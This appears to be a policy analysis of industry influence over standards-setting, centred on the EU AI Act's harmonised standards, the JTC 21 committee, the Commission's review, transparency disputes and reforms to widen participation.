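*Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development* (Balzarova and Castka, 2012) is probably the most useful study for AI standards. It concerns ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility for companies and other organisations. ISO sorted the people drafting it into six interest groups and, unusually, made their comments public.

The two researchers checked all 2,052 comments on one early draft against the next draft. They marked a comment as accepted if the new text adopted or clearly reflected it, and as rejected if the text ignored all or most of it. They marked comments as neutral if these were half successful or asked for no particular change. Both coded the same 20% of the comments to test whether they agreed, and their reliability score was 0.89, which is high.

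Their counts give these rates, leaving out comments from national mirror committees and those that all the groups submitted jointly:

| Group | People listed, February 2007 | Comments | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 91 | 683 | 27% | 19% |
| Government | 67 | 201 | 23% | 19% |
| Consumers | 41 | 250 | 30% | 24% |
| Labour | 25 | 89 | 28% | 18% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 63 | 264 | 25% | 14% |
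| Researchers, consultants and others | 77 | 236 | 29% | 20% |

Balzarova and Castka found no significant difference between the groups in the share of their comments that were accepted. They concluded that industry had the most influence because it commented the most. Industry got 186 comments accepted, compared with 25 for labour. Industry had more people, but it also wrote more comments per person on the list, about 7.5 compared with 3.6 for labour.

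The groups were probably not quite as equal as the paper suggests. It summarises each group's success in a coefficient that can run from −1 to 1, and all six groups score between 0.01 and 0.03. The coefficient multiplies the share of comments accepted by the gap between the shares accepted and rejected, which makes most differences look small. For industry, that is 0.27 × 0.08, or about 0.02. Acceptance rates were close, but consumers had 24% of their comments rejected and non-governmental organisations only 14%.

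One likely reason is that consumer representatives kept asking for certification, which ISO had ruled out before drafting began because the groups disagreed about it. Industry opposed certification, so it had what it wanted on perhaps the most important question before anyone wrote a comment, and a count of accepted comments does not reflect that.

Industry did lose some arguments. It opposed including how organisations govern themselves in the standard, but the drafters included it, as non-governmental organisations wanted. Groups also tended to succeed on their own subjects. For instance, the drafters accepted most of what consumer representatives proposed for the clause on consumers and rejected more of what others proposed.

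Over half of the comments were requests for improvements such as clearer or shorter wording. An accepted comment about repetition counts as much as an accepted comment about workers' rights, so groups with similar success rates could still differ greatly in what they gained. If two groups asked for the same change and it was accepted, both got credit, although one request might have been enough. The study also covers only one draft of one standard.

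### How to use this method on AI drafts

A researcher could do something similar for EN 18286, the quality-management standard for the AI Act, on which the working group received more than 1,100 comments in 2025. It would be worth changing the method in a few places:

1. Collect the comments, the draft they refer to, the next draft and the committee's written replies.
2. Ask the commenters whom they work for, since the comment forms don't show it.
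3. Sort the comments by what they would do to the text, such as correct the wording, turn a requirement into a recommendation, or add a test.
4. Have two people who don't know who wrote the comments judge whether the next draft adopted them.
5. Compare the groups' success rates for comments of the same kind.

The third step matters most. Suppose a company wants the bias standard to say that developers of CV software "should" test it every year, and a consumer group wants "shall". Either word in the next draft would give one of them what it wanted and affect job applicants. If companies succeeded with 40% of their requests to weaken requirements and consumer groups with 15% of their requests to strengthen them, that would be good evidence of unequal influence. The researcher would still have to check the replies for other reasons why requests succeeded or failed, such as a warning from the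 Commission that the stricter wording went beyond the Act.

Differences in acceptance rates would be hard to detect in small groups. If companies wrote 600 comments and had 25% accepted, and civil society wrote 100, civil society's acceptance rate would need to differ by about ten percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Splitting the comments by type would make the groups even smaller, so combining comments from several standards would help.

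CEN and CENELEC could let a researcher use the comments without publishing names. Until they do, someone could try the method on NIST's public comments.

### Countries that speak with one voice

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that a company's influence on international standards depends a good deal on how its own country organises standards work. According to the book's chapter on ISO and IEC, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, the two organisations' procedures favour countries that get involved early and take consistent positions. A company therefore needs to hear about new projects in good time and needs its country to agree on a position.

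European countries typically have one national standards body, which passes news to companies and collects their views. In the United States, hundreds of organisations write standards and often compete with one another. The American National Standards Institute represents the country at ISO but has limited authority over these organisations. An American manufacturer may hear about a project late, and then find other Americans arguing against it.

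In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) report their survey of firms in five countries in 2001 and 2002. They found that 87% of American firms and 95% of European ones expected more standards to be written internationally. The great majority of European firms favoured this, but American firms were almost evenly split. Büthe and Mattli explain the difference by arguing that American firms had more to lose because their institutions fitted the international ones badly.

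But firms could dislike international standards for other reasons. An American company with a large home market may not want to change products that already meet American standards.

In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli report that European interests tend to win at ISO and IEC, while American interests tend to win at the body that writes international accounting standards. This fits how well each side is organised, since the United States is well organised in accounting and badly organised in product standards, and Europe is the reverse. If economic power decided the outcome, the same side should win in both. The whole project drew on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews.

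But the voting rules also differ. At ISO, each European country has a vote and the United States has only one, whereas a board of individuals decides on accounting standards. Europe's greater number of votes could explain part of its advantage in product standards even if both sides were equally well organised. The evidence is also mostly what firms and experts told the researchers, rather than changes in the text of standards.

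To apply to AI, the theory has to account for companies that take part in standard-setting through several countries. If Microsoft can argue its case in the Irish and French mirror committees, it doesn't depend on how well Americans coordinate at home. European institutions could then be very influential without much benefit to European companies or consumers.

### American ciphers and Chinese facial recognition

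Governments also try to influence standards directly. In the 2010s, the US delegation wanted the ISO/IEC security committee to adopt Simon and Speck, two ciphers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed for small devices such as sensors. Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel had objected because they feared that the NSA knew how to break the ciphers.

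They had reason to be suspicious, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had suggested that the NSA put a secret weakness into an earlier encryption tool, which ISO had also standardised. Some experts also complained that the agency had not explained its design choices well enough. The NSA dropped the weaker versions of the ciphers in 2017, and the committee rejected the others in 2018.

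This is better evidence than almost anything from the AI committees, because it's public who wanted the ciphers, who objected and why, and what happened. It shows that experts from smaller countries can stop a proposal from a powerful government, even one with some of the world's best cryptographers. It does not show that the ciphers were unsafe, and nobody had published a practical attack on the full versions at the time. The refusal also did not apply to all of ISO and IEC, and another of their joint committees published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags that same year.

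The Chinese case concerns the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, where governments are members and companies can join for a fee. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. ITU standards are voluntary, but developing countries often adopt them as policy. A company whose cameras already fit the standard would have an advantage when a city there buys a surveillance system.

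The documents prove that Chinese companies were trying to write these standards. They are weaker evidence that the companies changed what the ITU would otherwise have adopted, or that the Chinese government was directing them, since wanting to sell cameras would be enough to explain their efforts. To establish more, a researcher would need to compare the proposals with the final texts and with the companies' products.

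Opposition may explain much of the difference between the two cases. Simon and Speck went to a committee full of cryptographers who knew what to look for and had a recent reason to distrust the sponsor. Human rights groups, the likely objectors to a facial-recognition standard, seldom take part in the ITU's technical work. A company doesn't need much power to get its text adopted if nobody else proposes one.

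### What published affiliations make possible

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, publishes the employers of the people in its groups. For *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) downloaded this data in July 2024 and used it to describe 195 groups without LinkedIn searches or questionnaires.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Organisations that supply half of the representatives in groups with restricted membership, such as those that write standards | 20 of 397 |
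| Google's representatives across all groups | 693, about three times as many as Microsoft |
| Member organisations' representatives who work for large companies | 69% |
| Member organisations' representatives whose employer has its headquarters in the United States | 66% |

The published data give only each member's employer, so the researchers used a language model to sort members into categories such as large companies, small firms and universities. They checked 60 of the results by hand and found 87% correct. The data and code are public, so anyone who disagrees with the categories can change them and count again, which would quickly settle the argument about whether consultants give industry a majority on JTC 21.

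Data on every group also show that overall totals can mislead. Among organisations active in the 38 largest groups, 91% put more than half of their people into one of five broad subjects. Large companies concentrated on browsers, advertising and privacy, and many took little part in the groups on accessibility for disabled people. An AI committee could similarly have a reasonable balance overall but very few consumer representatives in the group that writes about bias.

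Xavier and colleagues measured presence, not influence. They point out that each organisation has one vote however many people it sends, and that writing or editing a text or chairing a group may also significantly affect the outcome. But the W3C's records at least allow researchers to start by studying influence, instead of spending months finding out who was there.

### What should carry over to AI

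The finding most likely to apply to AI committees is that people who do more of the work have more influence. Studies found this in committees on technology and on social responsibility, and AI committees seem to depend on even fewer active people. If about 15 experts do most of JTC 21's drafting, a company that pays for two of them could have considerable influence even if the committee treats everyone fairly. Agreeing on a position with allies beforehand should also help in AI working groups, since they too look for consensus and are usually short of ready-made text.

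The equal success rates in ISO 26000 are less likely to apply to AI standards. ISO 26000 only gives guidance. A harmonised standard under the AI Act can affect whether a company has to change a product or pay for an outside assessment, so companies have more reason to resist an unwelcome requirement. ISO 26000 also had six recognised interest groups, an arrangement most AI working groups lack.

Simcoe's finding about delay could even be reversed for some AI standards. Internet companies were competing to have their own technology adopted, so adding more of them meant more disagreement. On a question such as how much bias is acceptable in CV software, most developers may want the freedom to decide for themselves. A committee of only developers might then agree quickly, and adding a trade unionist and a discrimination lawyer would slow it down. Speed would therefore be a poor sign that a committee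 writing such standards is working well.

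## Is an industry majority acceptable if public authorities check the result?

Public review makes an industry majority easier to defend for engineering questions than for choices between values. The European Commission can refuse a standard that does not meet the AI Act's requirements. But the Commission has little ground to reject the committee's choice when the Act permits several answers.

Whether industry has a majority on JTC 21 is in dispute. In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

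### The case for letting companies draft

People who build AI systems know things about them that are hard to learn any other way. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and an official might want CV-screening software to log everything it does. An engineer who runs such software would know that this would store a huge amount of applicants' personal data, most of it useless for finding out why the software rejected someone. She could also name the few values worth keeping.

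Companies also have to be able to follow the standard. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that the main users of harmonised standards are private organisations that want legal certainty. A provider that finds a standard unworkable can ignore it and defend its own method. If many providers did this, authorities would have to examine each method separately, which a small national authority might not manage. Because more companies might follow it, a moderately strict standard could protect more people than a very strict one.

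The public also gets the drafting free. By one estimate, about 15 people do most of JTC 21's work. If each gave one day a week for three years, they would work about 2,100 days, which would cost €1.7 million at €800 a day. The Commission could probably afford that, so the saving alone is a weak reason to rely on volunteers. Finding 15 people who know the subject and have no stake in it would be much harder.

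Corporate Europe Observatory proposed conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission also argued that in JTC 21 this requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

That is a good argument against a strict rule, but the Observatory mainly wanted disclosure. It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and to make consultants name their clients, and neither step would exclude anyone. The expert-group rules require independence from people who sit in a personal capacity, but they let companies and trade associations join as organisations that openly represent an interest. JTC 21's experts officially act in a personal capacity, so the strict rule might currently apply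 to them. CEN and CENELEC could avoid this by treating an IBM employee, for example, as a representative of IBM.

### What expertise cannot settle

The main objection to industry-led drafting is that some of the committee's decisions are about values. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took this view when she opened her inquiry, writing to the Commission's president that CEN and CENELEC would face "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

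Suppose a city uses software to pick out benefit claims for a fraud investigation, and 100 of its 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The supplier can set the software in two ways:

| Setting | Fraudulent claims found | Honest claimants investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 400 |
| Cautious | 70 | 100 |

An engineer can calculate these figures and may be able to improve both settings. But she can't determine from her training whether finding 20 more frauds justifies investigating 300 more honest people, some of whom may wait weeks for their money. The city and the claimants would probably disagree about this, and a committee that leaves the choice to the provider also takes a position.

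The need for expertise is a reason to have companies on the committee, but it doesn't show that they should have most of the seats. Ten engineers can explain how logging works about as well as 30 can. However, if few other people have time to attend, limiting company seats may only leave the committee with fewer drafters.

Consumer groups and academics are also unelected, so giving them the majority would not make the committee democratic. An alternative is to keep some decisions away from committees. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, asks the EU to write the principles and limits of standardisation into law. But Parliament and the member states would then have to settle questions such as what risk is "acceptable", which they left open in the AI Act, perhaps because they could not agree.

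Defenders of the system can also point out that the presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act, not to discrimination law, so a rejected job applicant can still sue the employer. The Act also lets authorities take measures against a system that complies with it but still endangers people's rights. But these remedies come after the harm, and many applicants never learn that software rejected them.

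### How the Commission checks a standard

The Commission first influences the standards through its request to CEN and CENELEC, which sets out what the standards must cover. For AI, the request also requires them to report every six months. According to the European Commission, each report must describe how they have helped the relevant interests, including small firms and civil society, to take part. They can meet this requirement without counting how many people from these groups took part.

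Commission officials attend the committee's meetings while it drafts. Seven have registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law, comment on drafts and warn of problems, but they have no vote and do not draft. This improves on the Commission's earlier reliance on outside consultants, when problems often emerged only after a standard was finished. However, the same unit also supplies expertise for the final assessment, and officials may be reluctant to reject wording they heard the committee discuss for months and never opposed.

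In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the Act. About a dozen officials from the AI Office, the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service) and other units compared the drafts with a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN-CENELEC. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

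Too little detail can be a drafting fault or a way to leave providers free to do as they like. The Commission gave no examples in its reply to the Ombudsman, so outsiders can't tell which of these it found.

For the final assessment, the Commission planned to use the same checklist. Under it, a standard should:

- agree with EU law without interpreting it or unsuitably repeating it;
- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
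- contain tests that other people can reproduce;
- set requirements for the product, rather than for the company's competence or resources.

The first two criteria are hard to satisfy together on the most contested questions. A committee that specifies how much remaining risk is "acceptable" is arguably interpreting Article 9 of the Act. A committee that doesn't specify it leaves providers a lot of room to choose arbitrarily.

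The last criterion fits badly with EN 18286, the quality-management standard, which is entirely about how a provider organises its work. The Commission still cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, so the Commission presumably applies the checklist with some flexibility.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, arguing that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A consumer group cannot lodge an objection itself and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

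Formal objections can also take a long time. The European Commission's *Draft Summary Record of the 22nd meeting of the CoS* (2021), from the committee where member states discuss standards policy, records 15 open objections, some apparently from before 2013. The Netherlands had launched one of them, about electric bicycles, in August 2019, and the Commission presented a draft decision on it at the meeting.

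The AI Act also expressly allows the Commission to use common specifications instead where standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power, though it was considering guidance to fill gaps left by the delays. It said it would reconsider using the power if it found a finished standard inadequate.

### What a reviewer can and cannot correct

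How much these checks can achieve depends on what is wrong with the standard.

| Problem | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| A clause conflicts with the Act | Refuse to cite the standard, or restrict the citation |
| The standard omits something the Act requires | Refuse to cite it and ask for more work, or write common specifications |
| A test is too vague for others to repeat | Object under the checklist |
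| The Act allows two measures of fairness, and the committee chose the one that suits developers | Probably nothing |
| Nobody drafted an option that the Act allows but does not require | Suggest it at a meeting and hope that someone takes it up |
| A company's employees wrote a clause to suit their employer | Nothing, unless the clause also fails for another reason |

The Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act shows that it is willing to reject a text that large companies reportedly wanted.

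The Commission has much less power over lawful choices. It told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal objectives and the committee has followed the proper procedure. For example, the group writing the bias standard might not think of letting job applicants comment on the choice of fairness measure, an omission that an applicants' representative might have noticed. An official who compares the draft with Article 10 of the Act, on data, would find nothing missing, because the article does not require this.

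Anyone can still propose such an option during the public enquiry, but by then the drafters have usually settled the structure, and they may have more than a thousand other comments to answer.

Deadline pressure also weakens the checks. The rules for hiring software take effect on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. If the Commission rejected the bias standard in mid-2027, providers would probably have to comply without one. Officials know this and may well accept a mediocre text that they would have sent back two years earlier.

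CEN and CENELEC's attempts to save time make the Commission's check more important. Besides allowing drafts to skip the final vote, they decided in October 2025 to use small drafting groups of already active experts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). This is a sensible way to finish a late document, but fewer people question the wording before the Commission sees it.

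### The secrecy rules

CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that take part in the work. The chair or convenor also presents a code of conduct at the start of every meeting. Under this code, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes must do so "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" unless they have consent. An expert who hears a Microsoft employee argue against a test may describe the argument afterwards but not attribute it to Microsoft.

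Rules like this let people try out an idea or concede a point without having it made public, and let an engineer disagree with her employer's usual position. They are harder to justify when they cover basic facts, such as how many members work for software companies.

In its January 2025 answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission cited data protection and copyright as its reasons for keeping the minutes and participant lists private. Data protection is a reason to be careful with names, but CEN-CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each type of employer without naming anyone. Copyright matters because CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, but they don't sell minutes, and few customers would stop buying standards if attendance lists were public.

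The Commission added that anyone interested can get access to the documents by registering with a national body and asking to take part. This may work for a researcher with enough time and money. But she would then have to follow the confidentiality rules, so she could not share what she learned about who said what.

The Commission's expert groups are much more open than standards bodies. In an earlier inquiry into these groups, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that its rules require their agendas and minutes to appear in a public register. It regards the groups as different in kind because they help it prepare laws and policies, while standards bodies are private organisations with their own procedures. That difference explains why the rules don't automatically apply to standards bodies, but it is a weaker reason for those bodies to be less open, since a harmonised standard becomes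 part of EU law and an expert group's advice does not.

The Commission's own lack of data on experts' employers is more worrying, because its officials can't systematically check whether everyone who supported a disputed clause worked for companies that would benefit from it. They could still judge each clause on its merits, but they wouldn't know which ones to examine most closely.

### What the Court opened to the public

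In 2018, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the rule of law requires free access to them. People must be able to find out what protection a standard gives them and whether a product meets it. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, because it could settle the case without doing so.

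The European Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards that it has cited in the Official Journal, because a standard has no legal effect before then. On this reading, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 on 14 October 2026. The text had been final for three months, but until that date nobody could claim a free copy under the ruling. The ruling also does not help anyone who wants to read a draft while it can still be changed.

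The Court also took no position on whether the public may see the papers behind a standard, including agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho made this point in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April.

The Commission argues for withholding such papers because they are not law and their release would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. This argument is plausible but incomplete. The Court found a public interest in the toy standards because they were law, but it did not say that such an interest exists only for law. In 2018 the same Court ruled against the Commission for withholding draft impact assessments, which officials prepare before proposing legislation. A future applicant could argue that the papers behind a harmonised standard are similar. The Commission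 could answer that private bodies, rather than officials, wrote the papers behind the standard.

Applicants also face a more basic difficulty, because the EU's access law covers only documents that an institution holds. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the agendas and minutes of the group writing the quality-management standard, the Commission replied that it did not receive them directly. Yet five officials in its AI Office unit can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its folders, and the committee uploads minutes there after each meeting. A court could decide whether the Commission "holds" a document that its staff can open on another organisation's platform, but the Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider, which it would have had to do before going to court.

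### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory instead complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that the Commission was breaching the rule of law by letting a few large companies dominate a secretive process that produces part of EU law.

The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, meaning failures to follow the law or the principles of good administration. She can't order them to do anything, and her mandate doesn't extend to private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. The inquiry was therefore about whether the Commission supervised the two bodies properly.

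Anjinho opened it on 26 September with 13 questions. She also asked to inspect documents, including any interim review results and a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She had noticed that the Commission told the Observatory it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". This seemed hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* judgment, in which the Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of their work.

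The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, about a month after the deadline. It called the quotation incomplete because the same answer had mentioned the Commission's power to review and refuse standards. But it described its responsibilities more fully than before, and accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. A company or citizen who thinks the Commission has neglected a standard can now cite that statement, which is probably one of the inquiry's more useful results.

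By the end of April, Anjinho found the Commission's monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness much clearer, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

She closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman gives three main reasons for finding no maladministration:

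- The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable throughout the process.
- It carries out a meaningful review of the substance before it approves a standard.
- It is working to increase civil society's participation.

The second finding supports the Commission's claim that its approval is more than a formality. It does not contradict the Observatory's complaint about who writes the drafts, because a careful review can follow an unbalanced drafting process. Anjinho also stressed that transparency matters in every procedure for designing measures that play a key role in implementing EU law, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

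EU institutions followed the Ombudsman's suggestions in 78% of cases, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). The Commission may be less likely to follow them here, because it can't publish JTC 21's minutes just by changing its own practice. It has to persuade CEN and CENELEC, whose rules forbid publication, or change the law.

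Seven weeks before the decision, the Commission published a draft regulation to replace the 2012 regulation that gives it most of the review powers described here (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The draft is meant to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Parliament and the member states can amend the draft, so they could add a duty to publish affiliations or minutes.

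## What would broaden participation, and has any of it worked?

Public money has probably brought more consumer, union and small-firm representatives into European standards committees. There is much less evidence that committees accept more of their proposals. Stronger reforms, such as giving these representatives votes or limiting how many people one company can send, are untried on JTC 21.

Each reform removes only some of the barriers. For example, a travel grant doesn't help a charity that has nobody to send, and a vote on the final text does little for a group that didn't take part in drafting it.

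### Paying people to take part

The EU helps fund the four Annex III organisations. The figures below for average yearly grants come from the European Commission, and the number of groups comes from CEN's report on its work in 2025.

| Organisation | Average EU grant per year | CEN groups open to it in 2025 | Grant per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS (small firms) | €1.65 million | 212 | €7,800 |
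| ANEC (consumers) | €1.37 million | 215 | €6,400 |
| ECOS (environment) | €833,000 | 236 | €3,500 |
| ETUC (workers) | €366,000 | 58 | €6,300 |

At €800 a day, the amounts in the last column would pay for four to ten days of an expert's time per group. Working on a standard one day a week takes about 47 days a year. The amounts actually available for each group are even smaller, because the grants also cover policy work and publicity, and the organisations follow CENELEC's groups too.

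They therefore have to choose. One expert working one day a week in each of JTC 21's five working groups would cost about €187,000 a year. That is 14% of ANEC's grant but half of ETUC's, which may help explain why ANEC has experts in all five groups.

EU funding for the four organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and the European Commission reports that they also took part in more technical discussions. This is some evidence that funding increases participation, but the EU was also passing more laws that rely on standards, so the organisations would have had more meetings to attend anyway. They still find it hard to contribute to international standards, which matters for AI because JTC 21 takes a good deal of text from ISO and IEC.

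Foundations have paid for some of the work on AI. ANEC used money from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, including Bulgaria, Cyprus and Greece. The experts received training in Brussels in April 2025 and planned to follow JTC 21's work at national and European level. The Mercator Foundation funded an earlier project by ANEC and BEUC, which ran from 2022 to 2024.

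Such grants often end before the work they support is finished. EUbusiness reports that the Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years, but ANEC planned the task force's work only for 2025. Most AI Act standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

ANEC also produced a checklist for judging whether a draft protects fundamental rights, which civil society groups can use when they comment during the public enquiry. The checklist is free to use and doesn't require a seat on a committee. It is not publicly known whether it has changed a standard.

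### What has worked in national committees

National bodies have tried several ways to attract consumer groups. CEN asked its members how many of their committees did work relevant to consumers' interests, and how many of those committees had consumer organisations taking part.

| Country | Relevant committees | Committees with consumer organisations | Support for consumer groups |
|---|---|---|---|
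| Austria | 30 | 30 | Under a law in force since 2023, a specialist agency represents consumers and disabled people |
| United Kingdom | 234 | 222 | BSI and the government fund a network of 50 consumer representatives |
| Spain | 170 | 78 | The national body signed a three-year agreement with a consumer organisation in 2025 |
| Belgium | 21 | 4 | Consumer and other societal groups get a discount |
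| Sweden | 200 | 30 | The national body changed its prices to make joining easier |
| Bulgaria | 40 | 0 | The national body sends invitations |

Dedicated funding seems to work better than discounts and invitations, probably because the membership fee is a small part of the cost of taking part. Bulgaria's best-known consumer organisation turned down its invitation because it lacked the money. The British government pays for the travel and accommodation of the consumer network's members, but they still have to find the time.

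This comparison is rough because the British and Swedish figures are partly estimates and each national body decides which committees are relevant. Poland counted only committees where consumer organisations were already members, so it scored eight out of eight.

Across CEN's 34 members, consumer organisations took part in 53% of the relevant committees. Britain and Germany account for almost half of those committees, and without these two countries the figure falls to 39%.

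The figures also don't show how many consumer representatives a committee has. Britain's AI committee could count as one where consumers are represented, with two people from civil society among its 89 members. Some representatives don't attend in practice. The Swiss standards body reported that one of its board members came from a consumer organisation but had been unable to attend its meetings.

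### Opinions and votes

Since 2017, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have been able to submit a formal "Opinion" on a draft standard during the enquiry and again at the final vote. SBS gained the same right in September 2024. The committee must consider the Opinion and reply, particularly if the Opinion is unfavourable, but can still go ahead with the draft.

CEN received 57 Opinions in 2025, of which 38 were favourable, 15 unfavourable and four abstentions. The organisations used the right, but these figures don't show whether any of the 15 objections changed a draft. CEN could publish what each objection asked for and what the committee did about it. With 15 cases a year, this would take a few days' work and give outsiders a regular record of accepted changes.

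A vote would give the organisations more power than an Opinion does. But the 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation lets only national bodies' delegates decide on standards that the Commission has requested, so giving ANEC a vote would probably require changing the law. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much ANEC's vote should count. CEN weights countries' votes by population, but nobody can say how many consumers ANEC speaks for.

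If each of the four organisations had one vote alongside CEN's 34 countries, together they would have 11% of the votes. They could decide a close vote but could rarely block a standard without support from some countries.

### Limits on industry and on single employers

Some American standards organizations already limit the share of votes that one interest can hold. The IEEE traditionally allows no interest more than a third of a balloting group. The American National Standards Institute applies a similar limit to the bodies that approve safety standards. Nobody seems to have tested whether these limits change the standards.

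Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people on JTC 21, 78 of them from companies and consultancies. To meet a one-third limit, the committee would have to exclude 46 of those 78 or recruit 91 people from elsewhere. Excluding them would be hard to defend on a committee that is already short of expertise, and recruiting that many people would take a lot of money.

Limiting votes instead of seats would avoid this, since nobody would have to leave. But JTC 21's working groups agree on drafts by consensus, so there are no votes to limit when members have the most influence over the wording.

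Limiting the number of people from one employer would have a smaller effect on the overall makeup. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four people in the Observatory's count. If each could send only two, the share of companies and consultancies would fall from 55% to 53%. The limit would be more useful against a practice several JTC 21 experts described, in which colleagues from one company represent different countries and appear to agree independently.

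The IETF, which writes internet standards, has a rule of this kind for the committee that chooses its leaders. No more than two of the committee's ten voting members may have the same main affiliation. To copy this rule, JTC 21 would have to find out who its experts work for. A company could still get round the rule by hiring consultants, unless the consultants had to name their clients.

### ISO 26000's balanced groups

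ISO let each country appoint up to six experts, one from each of six interest groups, to write ISO 26000, its guide to social responsibility. Brazil, a developing country, led the work jointly with Sweden from the start.

By the end of the work on ISO 26000, experts from 99 countries had joined, most of them developing countries. SC 42 has 75 member countries, about a third of them developing. ISO 26000 is therefore good evidence that an international committee can attract a much wider range of participants, though its subject, social responsibility, probably interests more organisations than AI testing does.

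The groups had equal numbers of reserved seats, but unions still had to find people to read the drafts. In early 2007, industry had more than three times as many participants as labour. The drafters accepted the groups' comments at similar rates, but industry wrote far more of them.

The process was expensive and took more than five years and eight international meetings. The same groups might need longer to agree on a standard with legal force.

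### Opening up the process

Making a committee more open costs less than paying for experts, but most reforms of this kind help people watch the drafting rather than take part in it.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Where something similar exists | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants name their clients | Other members don't know whose interests they are hearing | The EU's register of lobbyists | Some paperwork, and checking that the lists are complete |
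| Publish experts' employers | Nobody can measure the balance of interests | The web standards body W3C | Collecting the information |
| Publish minutes | Absent groups cannot follow the arguments | The IETF and the Commission's expert groups | Members may speak less freely, or settle disputes before the meeting |
| Make standards free to read | People affected by a standard may have to buy it | EU harmonised standards, after a 2024 court ruling | Lost sales for national bodies |
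| Publish very early drafts | Outsiders see a text only when its structure is settled | NIST's "zero drafts" | Staff time to read the comments |

Publishing committee members' employers would probably be the best first step. It is cheap, would settle most of the argument over industry's share of JTC 21, and wouldn't reveal what anyone said at a meeting. The committee also could not enforce a limit on any interest group's or employer's representation without it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wanted to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model first, though a table of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards.

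Free access to finished standards mainly helps small firms that have to comply with them and people who want to check a product. It does little for participation, because by then it is too late to change them. According to CEN, 97% of its national members already give small firms free access to drafts, and 85% provide drafts online.

NIST's zero drafts let outsiders comment before a standards committee has started work, early enough to question what the standard should cover. For example, a housing charity could argue that a standard on AI testing needs a section on tenant screening, without joining a committee or travelling. But companies can send comments too, and they have more staff to write them. The standards body that receives the draft can also remove anything the charity added. It is too early to know how much of NIST's drafts standards bodies will keep.

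### Letting the Commission lead the drafting

Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham and Patricia Shaw of the consultancy Beyond Reach want to move the most contested subjects out of the standards bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their "twin track" proposal:

- CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep standards whose main purpose is to make products work together or to provide minimum levels of health and safety protection.
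- The Commission would lead an open process to write common specifications where a product affects many groups, particularly if their interests conflict with the provider's or the subject is politically disputed.

Yeung and Shaw argue that the AI Act standards belong on the second track because they affect rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. They also see the committee's missed August deadline as an opportunity for the Commission to step in.

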